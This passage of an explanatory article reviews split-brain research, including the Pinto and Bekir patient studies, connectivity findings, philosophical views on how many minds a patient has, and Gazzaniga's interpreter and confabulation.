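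Volz and colleagues also predicted that cueing would convey position easily but identity only with difficulty, and wrote that the 2017 study had found exactly this. However, Pinto and colleagues reported that their patients recognised identity well above chance too, whichever way they responded. The prediction doesn't fit the published results, although cueing could still have helped when the patient had only a few options to choose from.

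Pinto, Villa and colleagues returned to these objections in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023). They argue that patients have no reason to develop elaborate cues, because ordinary eye and head movements let both hemispheres see everything. They also estimate that a cue carries about one bit of information, enough to settle one yes-or-no question, while most of the 2017 tasks needed more. L.B.'s case shows a way around this limit. Choosing among eight equally likely digits takes three bits, but a single signal was enough because its timing during the count identified the digit. This method takes time, which again makes the missing reaction times important.

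They now dismiss ipsilateral control as well, because they think it cannot support the fine movements that pointing requires. Yet Pinto, de Haan and others called its role unsettled in a 2020 review. In healthy people, both sides of the brain are active when one arm moves, and electrodes on the brain's surface pick up similar information about either arm. Neither finding shows that one hemisphere alone can deliberately direct the arm on its own side.

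### What both camps accept

The 2020 review is useful because researchers from both sides wrote it together, including Pinto and Lamme as well as Volz and Hillyard, who had signed the 2018 letter. In it, De Haan and colleagues agree that cutting the corpus callosum causes a broad but incomplete breakdown in how the hemispheres combine information, from perception to attention. Most patients cannot compare shapes or objects across the midline, but they can combine some simpler features, such as the alignment of lines.

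They also agree that patients can detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field and report them with either hand or aloud, as every patient had done with every stimulus tested up to then. Perception is more divided than the control of responses, at least under certain conditions. So the strict textbook rule is wrong as a general description of vision in these patients, whatever the explanation.

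They disagree about the mechanism and about whether a patient has one first-person point of view or two, but they agreed that the evidence could not settle the question. They recommended giving the same tests to as many of the surviving patients as possible, because patients differ so much and surgeons now rarely perform the full operation.

### D.D.C. compares two shapes, then remembers one

In early 2017, the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* reported that Pinto planned to test more patients to see whether the findings would replicate. The 2023 study returned to D.D.C., whose surgeons had removed the whole corpus callosum and most of the anterior commissure, to find out why someone who can report on both sides cannot compare them.

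In the first experiment, two shapes, each a square, circle or triangle, appeared for 0.12 seconds, both on the left, both on the right, or one on each side. D.D.C. said "same" or "different" and then rated his confidence from 1 to 3. Over 144 trials, he did better than chance when the shapes were on the same side but no better than chance when they were on opposite sides.

D.D.C. was more confident when he was guessing, giving the top rating on 52 per cent of those trials and on only 21 per cent of the trials he could do. He even remarked that the task was much easier when the shapes were on either side of the centre. Healthy people do find it easier that way, because both shapes are then closer to where they are looking. D.D.C. seems to have had the same impression of the task as healthy people, though he lacked their ability to do it.

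This result weakens the earlier use of confidence as a sign of conscious perception, because D.D.C. could be very sure of an answer unrelated to what was on the screen. He may still have seen each shape clearly and been wrong only about having compared them, so the 2017 ratings keep some value.

Pinto and colleagues suggest that the brain has two routes for combining the two sides. In healthy people, a fast, automatic route through the splenium joins the two halves of the picture in detail, without their being aware of it. Surgery destroys this route, but D.D.C. still trusts it. A slower, deliberate route survives, perhaps below the cortex, and carries more abstract information, such as the idea of a circle or the word for it.

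The second experiment was meant to force D.D.C. to use the deliberate route. A square or circle appeared on one side. After a pause, during which the experimenter checked that he was looking at the centre, a question mark or an "X" appeared on the same side or the opposite one. He had to choose "X" if he saw an "X", and say which shape he had seen if he saw a question mark. He was correct on 80.8 per cent of trials when the shape and the symbol were on opposite sides and 74.2 per cent when they were on the same side, a difference that was not significant. In a control test, he still could not directly compare the same stimuli across the midline.

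D.D.C. evidently can use information from both sides in one answer, though the figures are less impressive than they look. The trials with an "X" did not require him to remember the shape. On the question-mark trials alone, he scored 68.7 per cent for opposite sides and 58.7 per cent for the same side. The researchers describe this as almost perfect recollection and report that both scores were far above chance. Both are far above chance only if chance is one in three, as it would be for someone choosing blindly from the three options on the response screen. A patient who recognised the question mark and then guessed the shape would score 50 per cent. With no more than 48 trials of each kind, 58.7 per cent is about four more correct answers than such guessing would give. The score for opposite sides is still above 50 per cent, but by much less than it is above one in three.

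The same-side score is also a poor baseline, because D.D.C. answered aloud. When the shape and the symbol were both on the left, his speaking hemisphere had presumably seen neither, so these trials also needed a transfer of information. In the opposite-side trials, the speaking hemisphere lacked only which of two shapes, or which of two symbols, had appeared. A one-bit cue would have been enough to supply this, and the pause allowed time for one. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out cross-cueing.

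Pinto and colleagues think cross-cueing is unlikely here because another patient with a partial cut had failed a delayed matching task, so a delay alone does not let patients succeed. They add that patients would notice themselves using such a strategy, and none has mentioned one. L.B. did notice his own strategy, but if cues can be too slight for an experimenter to see, a patient may miss them too.

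### The new patients

The four German patients tested by Bekir and colleagues gave the dispute its first fresh cases in years. The study, which has Gazzaniga and Volz among its authors, reports that the classic disconnection returned in all three patients with complete cuts. These are the four patients' scores for locating a touch on the same hand or showing the matching spot on the other:

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
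|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Fully cut | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| BT | About 1 cm of splenium left | 70 to 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The visual results were similar. NR correctly reported how many fingers the experimenter held up four times out of five on the right, but only twice out of five on the left. TJ scored three out of three on the right and none out of three on the left. LJ has no scores for this task because he had trouble keeping his eyes still.

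Bekir and colleagues report no evidence of unified control and conclude that cross-cueing may explain the results from Amsterdam. Their data challenge the idea that one agent has ready access to both sides of the body, because a single agent who feels the whole body should not deny, as TJ did, feeling anything in the left hand. The study also conflicts with work by de Haan, Pinto and others on D.D.C.'s generation of patients, who could detect and locate touches with either hand.

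But the German tests did not repeat the central 2017 experiment. In the visual tests, every patient answered aloud. The researchers say they should have added answers with the left hand, to check that the trouble was in speaking and not in seeing. Without those answers, the study cannot show whether the side of the screen and the type of response interact. The researchers also did not test whether patients could simply notice or locate something on the left, and both camps agree that answers cross in those tasks.

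With so few trials, the failures are less certain than the successes. NR had to match at least five of eight touches between his hands to beat chance at the usual threshold. A patient whose true success rate was 50 per cent would fall short of that about 64 per cent of the time. Only TJ's score, from 30 trials, clearly rules out a moderate ability. The researchers also cut some tasks short when a patient was struggling, which gave the patient no chance to improve. They did not publish their plan of tests and analyses before collecting the data, which would have shown whether they had fixed their rules for stopping in advance.

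Time since surgery may matter more than any of these differences. TJ, LJ and NR took the tests 6 to 34 months after surgery, while D.D.C. and D.D.V. had lived with divided brains for decades. De Haan and colleagues had already suggested that the hemispheres might communicate poorly at first, and that patients might later learn to use subcortical pathways, ipsilateral control or cues. If so, both sets of results could be correct, for patients at different stages.

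The three patients show no such trend. NR, tested just six months after surgery, did best between the hands, while TJ, tested after almost three years, was at chance. But NR was 18 at the time and TJ was 52, and TJ may have had some abilities in both hemispheres before the operation. Three patients are too few to separate the effect of time from those of age and individual differences.

### Brain activity after partial and complete cuts

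Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, compared brain activity in patients with partial and complete cuts of the corpus callosum. They measured functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in separate regions rises and falls together. Patients with some fibres left at the rear kept widespread connectivity between the hemispheres. In patients with complete cuts, this connectivity was extensively disrupted.

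The most striking case is BT. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, explains that BT's surgeon had intended to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, said that BT's brain looked normal and fully synchronised. The team found signs of unusual routing between the front and back of the brain, and suspects that over six years BT's brain rerouted its signals through the remaining centimetre of the corpus callosum.

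BT's scans and behaviour support each other, but without tests from the months after surgery the researchers can't say whether his brain reorganised or never lost its integration. His case casts doubt on subcortical pathways as a complete explanation. All four German patients kept those pathways, yet only BT, with his strip of splenium, passed every test. Pinto's patients had no such strip, according to their scans, so something else must have let them answer across the midline.

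Some coordination between the hemispheres can remain long after a complete cut. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues, 2024) reports scans of six Italian patients 18 to 24 years after their last operation, five of them with complete cuts. While the patients lay still, networks involved in basic sensation were often active on both sides, but networks involved in higher functions were often active on one side only. These included the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves and others. The paper attributes the remaining coordination to pathways below the cortex.

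This division resembles what patients can do, since simple features and positions cross more readily than meanings or detailed pictures. But activity that rises and falls together on both sides does not prove that information passes between them, because the shared brainstem and heartbeat could produce the same pattern. Marcantoni and colleagues also describe an exceptional older patient, scanned four decades after a commissurotomy, who had strong links between the visual areas of the two sides and could match shapes across the midline.

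Following the same people over time would show whether years of adjustment explain the gap between the German patients' results and those of Pinto's patients. Miller's team has begun to do this, and Fernandez reports that Miller expects the reorganisation within the first year. If that is also true of complete cuts, TJ and LJ have finished adjusting and should still fail to match touches between their hands in ten years. If they slowly begin to succeed, the decades that D.D.C. and D.D.V. had to adapt would become a much better explanation of those two patients' results.

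## How many minds a split-brain patient has: the philosophical positions

Following patients for longer would show how information comes to cross a divided brain. It might not show how many minds a patient has, because researchers and philosophers disagree about what must remain unified for a mind to count as one.

### What has to stay together

De Haan and colleagues ask about subject unity, which means that all the experiences in a system belong to one subject with one first-person point of view. If each hemisphere has its own point of view, the patient lacks subject unity, however well the hemispheres cooperate.

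Access unity concerns what a person can do with experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) gives the example of a driver at a red light who watches protesters cross the road while a song plays on the radio. She can mention both in conversation and use both in reasoning, so the two experiences have access unity. The term would still apply to a copy of the driver that behaved the same way but had no experiences, so access unity cannot be the same as subject unity. The disconnection syndrome is a partial loss of access unity.

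Unity of action is the control of the whole body by one coordinated system. Pinto's group inferred from it that a split-brain patient is a single conscious agent, although separate agents can also coordinate, as conjoined twins do. Schechter examines this inference in a paper whose abstract appears in the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025). Two kinds of split behaviour first suggested that consciousness divides, and one of them tends to fade over the years. Schechter argues that an account of conscious unity based on integrated movement would be quite different from the familiar ones, and she asks whether unity of action is a kind of conscious unity at all.

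Philosophers also speak of a stream of consciousness, meaning the experiences that a person has together. A driver who sees protesters while hearing a song has one experience that takes in both. Someone with two streams would have two separate sets of experiences at once. Philosophers disagree about whether that would make two subjects, two minds or two persons.

### A different word on each side

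Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, tests theories of the split brain on a single trial. The word "key-ring" flashes on a screen so that "key" falls in the patient's left visual field and "ring" in the right. The patient typically says she saw only "ring", but with her left hand she may pick out a picture of a key and ignore pictures of a ring and a key-ring. Nothing she says or does suggests that she read the whole word.

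*Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* presents the resulting puzzle as three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

- Each person has exactly one mind.
- A split-brain patient has two minds.
- A split-brain patient is one person.

The key-ring trial supports the claim that the patient has two minds, because each hemisphere seems to have read a word that the other missed. Her daily life supports the claim that she is one person, since her friends deal with one individual and she reports feeling unchanged. People rarely state the rule of one mind per person because it is so familiar. When a friend makes you a promise, you judge how reliable she is without wondering whether she contains a second being who never keeps promises.

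*Hemispheric disparity theory* (Wafa, 2026) gives a version of the contradiction in which the last claim is that patients' observed and reported experience is largely unified. The real conflict is between having two minds and being one person. Wafa's version is weaker than it looks, because a patient could have two streams of consciousness and still report only one, if only one of them controlled speech.

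### Two minds, in patients or in everyone

Schechter's book describes a trial reported in 1968 by Sperry, who believed that split-brain patients have two minds. A dollar sign appeared on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen a question mark. He then closed his eyes and drew a dollar sign with his left hand. When the experimenter asked what he had drawn, he said without hesitation that it was a question mark.

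Nobody disputes that the dollar sign reached only the right hemisphere until the patient opened his eyes and looked at the paper. The dispute is about whether the right hemisphere saw the dollar sign and knew what it was drawing, and whether the left hemisphere was surprised by the result. These claims could be facts about two minds, or just a vivid way of describing the flow of information.

One way to avoid concluding that split-brain patients have a second mind is to deny that the right hemisphere is conscious. Some early writers denied it because the right hemisphere usually cannot speak. Bayne rejects the idea of two streams of consciousness but thinks this a poor argument, since it would also imply that infants and people who have lost their language are not conscious. Parfit points out in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that people whose left hemisphere has been destroyed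 respond much as the right hemisphere does in a split-brain patient, and nobody thinks they are automata. These arguments make it likely that the right hemisphere is conscious, but they don't show that its consciousness is separate from the left hemisphere's.

The idea that people have two minds is older than split-brain surgery. In 1844 the English physician Arthur Wigan argued that everyone has two, partly because some people still managed reasonably well after losing nearly a whole hemisphere. The psychologist William McDougall disagreed and offered to test his view on himself. If he ever became incurably ill, the physiologist Charles Sherrington was to cut his corpus callosum. McDougall expected his consciousness to remain whole, but he never had the operation.

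In *The case for mental duality*, Puccetti (1981) revived Wigan's conclusion. On his account, the two hemispheres of an intact brain have separate conscious experiences, and the corpus callosum copies information from each to the other. Both hemispheres therefore experience the whole scene, and neither has reason to suspect that the other is there. Surgery stops this copying, so the experiences of the two existing minds begin to differ.

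Puccetti also tries to explain why the silent hemisphere never seems to resent it when the speaking one denies its existence. He argues that it would have known before the operation that it was not producing speech, so its position has not changed. This is ingenious, but it assumes that the silent hemisphere had a separate view of itself all along, which is what Puccetti needs to prove. His theory is also very hard to test in healthy people, because two minds with matching experiences would behave much like one.

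Another problem for the idea of two separate minds is that the separation varies between tasks and between patients. Bayne points out that N.G. could not match a pattern felt with her right hand to one on the left of a screen, but could match one felt with her left hand to one on the right. L.B. could name things on his left but not compare them with things on his right, while N.G. could compare them but not name those on her left. If surgery had produced two completely separate minds, every patient should fail the same tasks, in both directions.

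Supporters of two minds can answer that information passes between the hemispheres by the routes below the cortex, and that two people who pass notes are still two people. That answer works for occasional messages but less well for emotion or a general sense of the surrounding space, which the hemispheres may share continuously. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), leading neuropsychologists have often assumed a divided mind, while most philosophers have resisted the idea, some because of this remaining integration and others because of the legal and moral consequences of finding two beings in one body.

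### One mind with limits on what it can report

Charles Marks and Michael Tye tried to reconcile the results with the claim that a split-brain patient has one mind. On their view, as Bayne reports it, a patient's consciousness splits into two streams under experimental conditions but is a single stream in everyday life. This explains why patients seem ordinary to their families but behave strangely in psychologists' experiments.

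Bayne objects that the patient's brain has the same wiring in the laboratory as at home. Demanding tasks don't split consciousness in other people, so it is unclear why sitting in front of a screen should split the patient's. Marks and Tye could reply that the experiment changes the input, since at home both hemispheres usually see the same things. But similar input would explain why two streams of consciousness agree without making them one, just as two people watching the same film do not share a single stream.

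A more radical reply is that consciousness depends on more than the brain. Adrian Downey, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, argues that patients make up for the severed corpus callosum by using factors outside the brain. If those factors help to constitute consciousness, its structure could change when a patient goes from everyday life into the laboratory. Few other positions in the debate need this assumption, and people who reject it have no reason to accept the explanation.

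Other philosophers think the patient has one mind even during the experiment. They say that the patient experiences "key" and "ring" together but cannot use them together. On this view, the patient has subject unity without access unity. Bayne and David Chalmers proposed it in 2003, and it resembles Pinto's view that one agent receives two unconnected streams of visual information. The patients' failure to compare things across the midline makes Bayne and Chalmers's proposal hard to accept, and *A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025) begins from that failure.

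Bayne and Chalmers supported their view with George Sperling's memory experiment, in which people briefly saw an array of letters and could report only some of them, though they seemed to have seen more. By 2008 Bayne had found two problems with the comparison. Unlike split-brain patients, Sperling's participants said they had seen more than they could report. A general limit on reporting also cannot explain why the patient says "ring" but not "key", which is no harder to say.

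Bayne also argues that if a person experiences two things together, there must be an experience with both as its content. A patient with that experience should show some sign of it, and none appears in the key-ring trial. This doesn't refute the one-mind view, because someone could hold that experiences can be joined without their contents being joined. But defenders of the one-mind view have to posit an experience for which the patient's words and actions provide no evidence.

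### One stream that moves between hemispheres

Bayne favors the switch model, which he takes from the psychologist Jerre Levy. On this model, a single stream of consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention shifts. In the key-ring trial, the patient is conscious of "ring" while she speaks and of "key" while her left hand chooses a picture. She is never conscious of both at once, and the switch happens too fast for an observer to notice.

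The evidence comes from a 1972 experiment in which Levy and her colleagues showed patients composite faces. If each hemisphere had consciously seen a different face, the two hemispheres might have disagreed about which face the patient should choose. Levy found no sign that the hemisphere that did not respond objected or had perceived anything. She had first interpreted the experiment as evidence of two streams of consciousness, but changed her mind for this reason.

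Other results support the same view. When Teng and Sperry gave six patients dots or numerals to count, the patients could report those shown on either side alone, but missed many when they appeared on both sides at once. Later studies found that a demanding task for one hemisphere can slow the other. Bayne adds that the thalamus and other structures deep in the brain, which seem essential to consciousness, remain undivided.

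An obvious difficulty is that patients rarely notice any switching, though people usually notice when their experience changes abruptly. Bayne suggests that the stream of consciousness may seldom leave the left hemisphere in ordinary life, and that brain damage can also remove the ability to notice what is missing. He cites patients in Milan who ignored the left side of space after a brain injury. When they imagined standing in the cathedral square with their backs to the cathedral, they left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing it from the opposite end, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described, and the contradiction did not trouble them.

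J.W.'s success in the memory test with two grids is harder for Bayne to explain, because J.W. did not know which grid the experimenter would ask about. If he was conscious of only one side at a time, either the other hemisphere took in and remembered its pattern unconsciously, or his consciousness switched between hemispheres very quickly. Both are possible, but the more the supposedly unconscious hemisphere can do, the less reason there is to call it unconscious, and Bayne himself uses the right hemisphere's abilities to argue that it can be conscious.

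### No whole number of minds

Nagel's *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971) was the first article by a philosopher devoted to these patients. He considered whether they have one mind, two minds, or one that becomes two during experiments, and found every answer unacceptable. He suggested that such a person may have no whole number of minds, because the ordinary idea of a mind assumes a degree of integration that healthy brains have, and split brains fall somewhere between the clear cases of one mind and two.

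Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, explains how the problem of counting minds in split-brain patients can make the idea of a person look doubtful. Many philosophers define a person in terms of a mind or a unified consciousness. If it makes no sense to count minds in some human beings, we cannot use that definition to count persons either.

The idea that a brain can be partly integrated is easy to accept, but one and a half points of view are much harder to understand. Michael Lockwood's theory of partial unity describes the possibility more exactly. If a bell rang during the key-ring trial and both hemispheres heard it, the patient could, on Lockwood's theory, experience "key" together with the bell, and "ring" together with the same bell, without experiencing "key" and "ring" together. The patient would then have neither one complete stream of consciousness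 nor two separate ones.

Patients' hemispheres share some information but not all, which fits partial unity better than it fits two separate minds or one unified mind. In one set of experiments, three patients could make higher-or-lower judgements about items on opposite sides, but could not say whether the items were the same. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought these results might show a partly unified consciousness. Marcel (1994) replied that they might have little to do with consciousness, because the brain could compare the items without the person being aware of both.

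The deeper objection is that partial unity may not make sense. Bayne contrasts it with a bat's experience, which nobody can imagine but most people can accept exists. He finds it hard to conceive of an experience of the bell that belongs with "key" and also with "ring" while those two remain apart. Even Lockwood had doubts. *Partial Unity of Consciousness* (Schechter 2014) nevertheless offers a preliminary defence. Failing to conceive of partial unity is weak evidence against it when everyone trying has an intact corpus callosum, and the theory's fit with the patients is probably a better guide.

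### Parfit and the idea of a deeper self

Derek Parfit wrote that split-brain cases drew him into philosophy, and he used them to argue about what a person is. He imagines a patient looking at the centre of a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, with "How many colours can you see?" written on each half. Both hands write "Only one". When the question changes to which colour it is, one hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue".

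Parfit concludes that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness but is not two people. He then asks what unites the experiences within each stream. Many people would say that they belong to the same self, a subject that exists over and above the brain, the body and the experiences. Parfit calls this the Ego Theory. But if one person has both streams, belonging to that person cannot be what unites each stream, because it would unite all the experiences in a single stream.

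A defender of the Ego Theory could say that the patient contains two subjects, neither of which is a person. Parfit thinks this makes the theory much less plausible, since these extra subjects explain nothing. He thinks we need only say that one state of awareness includes seeing red and moving one hand, and another includes seeing blue and moving the other. He prefers the Bundle Theory, on which a person's life is a long series of mental events linked by causal relations such as memory. On this view persons exist, but not as something separate that the events happen to.

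Parfit extends the point to survival over time. Suppose surgeons replaced some proportion of your cells with exact copies. At 1 per cent the result would clearly be you, and at 100 per cent many people would call it a replica. In the middle cases, he says, there is no hidden answer to whether the result is you. He compares this to a club that stops meeting and reappears years later with the same name and rules. Once we know these facts, it's pointless to insist that it must be either the old club or a new one.

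Parfit's use of split-brain patients is weakest in its premise that they have two streams of consciousness. If the switch model is right, or if one mind experiences both sides, the Ego Theory has no second stream to explain. His patient is also imaginary, and in real patients control of the arms is not so cleanly divided between the hemispheres. *Split Brains* also argues that preferring the Bundle Theory does not determine how many persons survive the operation. Parfit admits that his argument is not a refutation. His cell-replacement thought experiment does not depend on the patients, so much of his argument against a deep fact of identity would survive even if their consciousness proved to be unified.

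### Two thinkers who make up one person

Schechter rejects the assumption that each person has only one mind. She holds that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers, one associated with each hemisphere, who together make up one person.

Her case for two thinkers depends on how mental states affect each other. In most people, the belief that it is raining and the wish to stay dry combine directly, and the person takes an umbrella. In a split-brain patient, a state in one hemisphere can often affect the other only through behaviour or the outside world. A patient whose right hemisphere has read "cat" might trace the letters with his left hand on the back of his right hand so that the left hemisphere can feel them, which is closer to passing a message than to having a thought.

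The main objection is that the hemispheres may share emotions, attention and a rough picture of the surroundings through the undivided structures beneath the cortex, without exchanging messages. Schechter accepts that the two thinkers are not fully separate, but argues that this direct interaction is limited and is not the main reason patients behave so coherently. She also limits her claim to particular patients. She thinks it is true of P.S., V.P., J.W., L.B. and probably one other, but perhaps not of N.G., whose hemispheres were never as independent.

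Unlike Puccetti, Schechter does not think that people with intact brains also have two minds. She also does not count a split-brain patient's two thinkers as two persons, because neither can tell itself apart from the other as separate persons can. She holds that being a person depends partly on taking part in social practices such as making promises and answering for them, and the two thinkers do this as one.

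This accounts for both the laboratory results and the patient's ordinary life, but it depends heavily on its definition of a person. Someone who thinks that any being that can think about itself is a person would count two persons, and no experiment on the patients could show that this definition is wrong. Schechter recognises that changing the idea of a person is a serious drawback, but argues that one rare exception need not change how we think about everyone else.

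### What the positions predict

All these positions allow the patient to say "ring" and pick out a key, so the key-ring trial cannot decide between them. They differ over what she experiences and over which further evidence would cause them trouble:

| Position | What the patient experiences | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two minds (Sperry, Puccetti) | "Key" in one mind and "ring" in the other, at the same time | Continuous sharing between the hemispheres |
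| One mind that divides in experiments (Marks, Tye) | Two streams during the trial, one before and after | Evidence that the streams stay separate at home |
| One mind with limited access | Both words together, though she cannot use them together | Her failure to report having seen more than she can say |
| One stream that switches (Levy, Bayne) | One word, then the other | Evidence that both hemispheres are conscious at once |
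| Partial unity (Lockwood) | Both words apart, each together with shared experiences such as a bell | Proof that the idea is incoherent |
| Two streams without a deeper self (Parfit) | "Key" in one stream and "ring" in the other | Evidence of a single stream |
| Two thinkers in one person (Schechter) | "Key" for one thinker and "ring" for the other | Rich, direct interaction between the hemispheres |

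The switch model is the easiest to test because it predicts that only one hemisphere is conscious at a time. Reliable evidence that both were conscious at once would refute it, but would not decide between the two-minds view, partial unity and Schechter's theory, which all allow this.

### What theories of consciousness predict

The number of minds in a split brain also matters for general theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it from specialised, unconscious systems to a central workspace, mainly in the frontal regions. De Haan and colleagues note that the theory is not very explicit about split-brain patients. But each hemisphere has its own frontal regions and can broadcast within itself, so the theory seems to imply two conscious agents after surgery.

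Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, states that the operation produces two separate subjects of experience. His integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information. A camera sensor with a million light detectors can be in an enormous number of states, but each detector works alone, so cutting the sensor into separate detectors would change nothing. In a conscious brain, by contrast, the parts affect one another.

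Tononi measures this integration with a quantity called Φ (phi). To find it for a group of elements S, he divides the group into two parts, A and B. He replaces the output of A with random noise and works out how much the response of B depends on it, in bits. This is the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). He does the same in the other direction and adds the results. Then he looks for the division where the connection is weakest, after allowing for the size of the parts. For that division,

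Φ(S) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

A group is a "complex", and therefore a subject of experience, if its Φ is above zero and it does not lie inside a larger group with a higher Φ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each hemisphere has a Φ of 100 bits and the connections left after surgery carry only 5. The weakest division of the whole brain is then the one between the hemispheres, so the whole has a Φ of 5. Each hemisphere has a higher Φ than the whole, so each counts as a separate subject. In an intact brain, the whole can have a higher Φ than either hemisphere, in which case the hemispheres are not separate subjects.

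Read literally, this 2004 definition has the odd result that a split-brain patient would have three subjects, two vivid and one very faint. The faint one would be the whole split brain, which has a Φ of 5 and also qualifies as a complex because it is not part of anything larger. The number of subjects also depends on how much information still crosses between the hemispheres, so a patient like BT, who has a centimetre of splenium left, might have only one.

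Recurrent processing theory, which Pinto's co-author Victor Lamme helped to develop, separates consciousness from attention, access and report. It therefore allows experiences to belong to one mind even when the brain does not combine their contents. De Haan and colleagues suggest that split-brain patients may simply have an unusually large gap between what they experience and what they can report. They cite experiments like Sperling's as evidence that healthy people have a smaller gap, so their view also faces Bayne's objection that patients do not claim to have seen more than they reported.

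Proof that split-brain patients remain one subject would be a serious problem for integrated information theory, and probably for global workspace theory. Proof that they are two subjects would be a smaller problem for recurrent processing theory, because it allows a single mind but does not require one.

### Reading a choice from each hemisphere

De Haan and colleagues mention a 1990 study that looked for consciousness in the P300, an electrical brain signal that may reflect the conscious processing of a target. When split-brain patients saw targets on both sides at once, the signal was smaller than when a target appeared on one side. This suggests that the hemispheres share something, which fits the switch model. But two minds drawing on a limited supply of attention could produce the same result.

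Their proposed test of free choice would be more informative. A scanner would read each hemisphere's decision from what the patient imagines, adapting a method that researchers have used with patients in a vegetative state, who cannot speak or move to answer. With four options, two agents choosing independently and at random would agree on about one trial in four, while a single agent should produce matching signals almost every time. Under the switch model, only one hemisphere at a time should produce a clear signal. The test could not distinguish Sperry's view from Schechter's, because the hemispheres would choose independently on both views, which differ over whether two minds can make up one person.

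The right hemisphere would have to understand the instructions and form the mental images, which earlier studies suggest it can do in at least some patients. The scan would also have to show which hemisphere formed an image, which may be difficult if mental imagery in one hemisphere also affects the other through pathways below the cortex.

Nobody seems to have published a result from such a test in the medical literature. According to Schechter's book, surgeons in the United States now perform at most a partial callosotomy on adults, so new adult participants would have to come from countries where surgeons sometimes still cut the whole corpus callosum.

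## The interpreter and the meaning of confabulation

However many minds a split-brain patient has, the speaking hemisphere has to explain actions the other hemisphere started, and often its only clue is what the left hand has just done.

### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The best-known example of a patient explaining such an act comes from P.S., the boy who spelled out answers in Scrabble letters. *The Hemispheres Work Together With Some Specialization*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, traces the example to Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978), who described their work with P.S. in *The Integrated Mind*.

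Two pictures flashed in front of P.S. at the same moment. A chicken's claw in his right half-field reached his left hemisphere, and a snow scene in his left half-field reached his right hemisphere. He then had to point to the cards that best matched what he had seen. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, a summary of Gazzaniga's 1998 account, explains that each picture matched one of four cards, all visible to both hemispheres. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow.

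When an experimenter asked P.S. why he had picked those cards, he said, "Oh, that's simple." He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014), a review that Gazzaniga co-wrote, quotes the reply.

The left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had seen the claw, the cards and the left hand's choice, but not the snow. Its answer fitted all the information it had but left out the picture that had led the left hand to choose the shovel.

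There is a small chance that the answer was true. Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, so the left hemisphere could have moved the left hand and chosen the shovel for the chicken shed. With four cards, a random choice would also have been the shovel a quarter of the time. But if the left hemisphere had guided both hands, it would probably have pointed both at the chicken, and a random choice is unlikely because patients generally found these matches easy. The snow is a much more likely cause of the choice.

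### The command to walk

In another kind of trial, the experimenter flashes an instruction to the right hemisphere. In the example given by Macmillan Learning (2024), a psychology textbook, the instruction is "Walk". The patient gets up and starts walking, and when asked why, he says, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." In the 2014 review, the instruction is to stand, and the patient insists that he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

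It is unclear from the accounts whether these are two events or two versions of the same event. Gazzaniga and LeDoux's book also described trials with commands, but the stories about drinks appeared in Gazzaniga's later writing. The review's version comes from a paper that he and Miller published in 2009.

The Coke answer is harder to judge than the shovel answer because it is partly a plan. A man who finds himself walking to the door may well decide to fetch a drink, and he may mean it by the time he says so. He would then be right about what he intended to do next but wrong about why he got up.

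### What Gazzaniga meant by the interpreter

Gazzaniga had named the interpreter by the late 1970s, according to Bower's *Whole-Brain Interpreter* (1996), a *Science News* profile of him. The term refers to a system in the left hemisphere that constructs theories about why we act as we do. According to Weber State University's summary of the argument, many brain processes that move the body and change a person's mood run more or less independently and outside awareness. The conscious person learns of them from their effects, which the interpreter has to explain with whatever information reaches it. Drawing on Gazzaniga's book *Mind Matters*, the summary concludes that conscious life is an "afterthought".

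Surgery had cut P.S.'s speaking hemisphere off from the system that chose the shovel. Gazzaniga claims that everyone's interpreter similarly lacks access to much of the brain, including parts it is still connected to.

The definition of the interpreter also widened. In 1977 LeDoux and colleagues suggested that the special nature of human consciousness was closely tied to language. By 1996 Gazzaniga was describing to Bower a mechanism "constantly trying to find relationships between events" in the world and working out where a person stands in relation to others. He suspected that it also lets conscious feelings arise from automatic trains of thought. The definition changed partly because some patients' right hemispheres could recognise words but could not pick out cause and effect, so language no longer seemed enough to make a hemisphere an interpreter. By 2000 Gazzaniga was using the interpreter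 to explain how people make sense of events in general, including their own behaviour.

According to the 2014 review, the left hemisphere tends to propose explanations, while the right tends to check them against the evidence and reject those that do not fit. The review also cautions that "the left hemisphere" is shorthand for specialised processes within it, which need not all work this way.

The wider definition makes the interpreter a more interesting idea, but that definition needs more evidence. The answer about the chicken shed shows how one patient explained what his own hand had done, but not that the same system works out why a log catches fire or produces the feeling of being one person.

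### Confabulation, lying, guessing and inference

Researchers usually call what P.S. said a confabulation, which means a sincere, confident account that is not based on the facts it claims to report. This definition excludes lies, which are not sincere, and guesses that the speaker knows are guesses, which are not confident. A confabulated reason could still be correct by luck, because the definition depends on where the account comes from.

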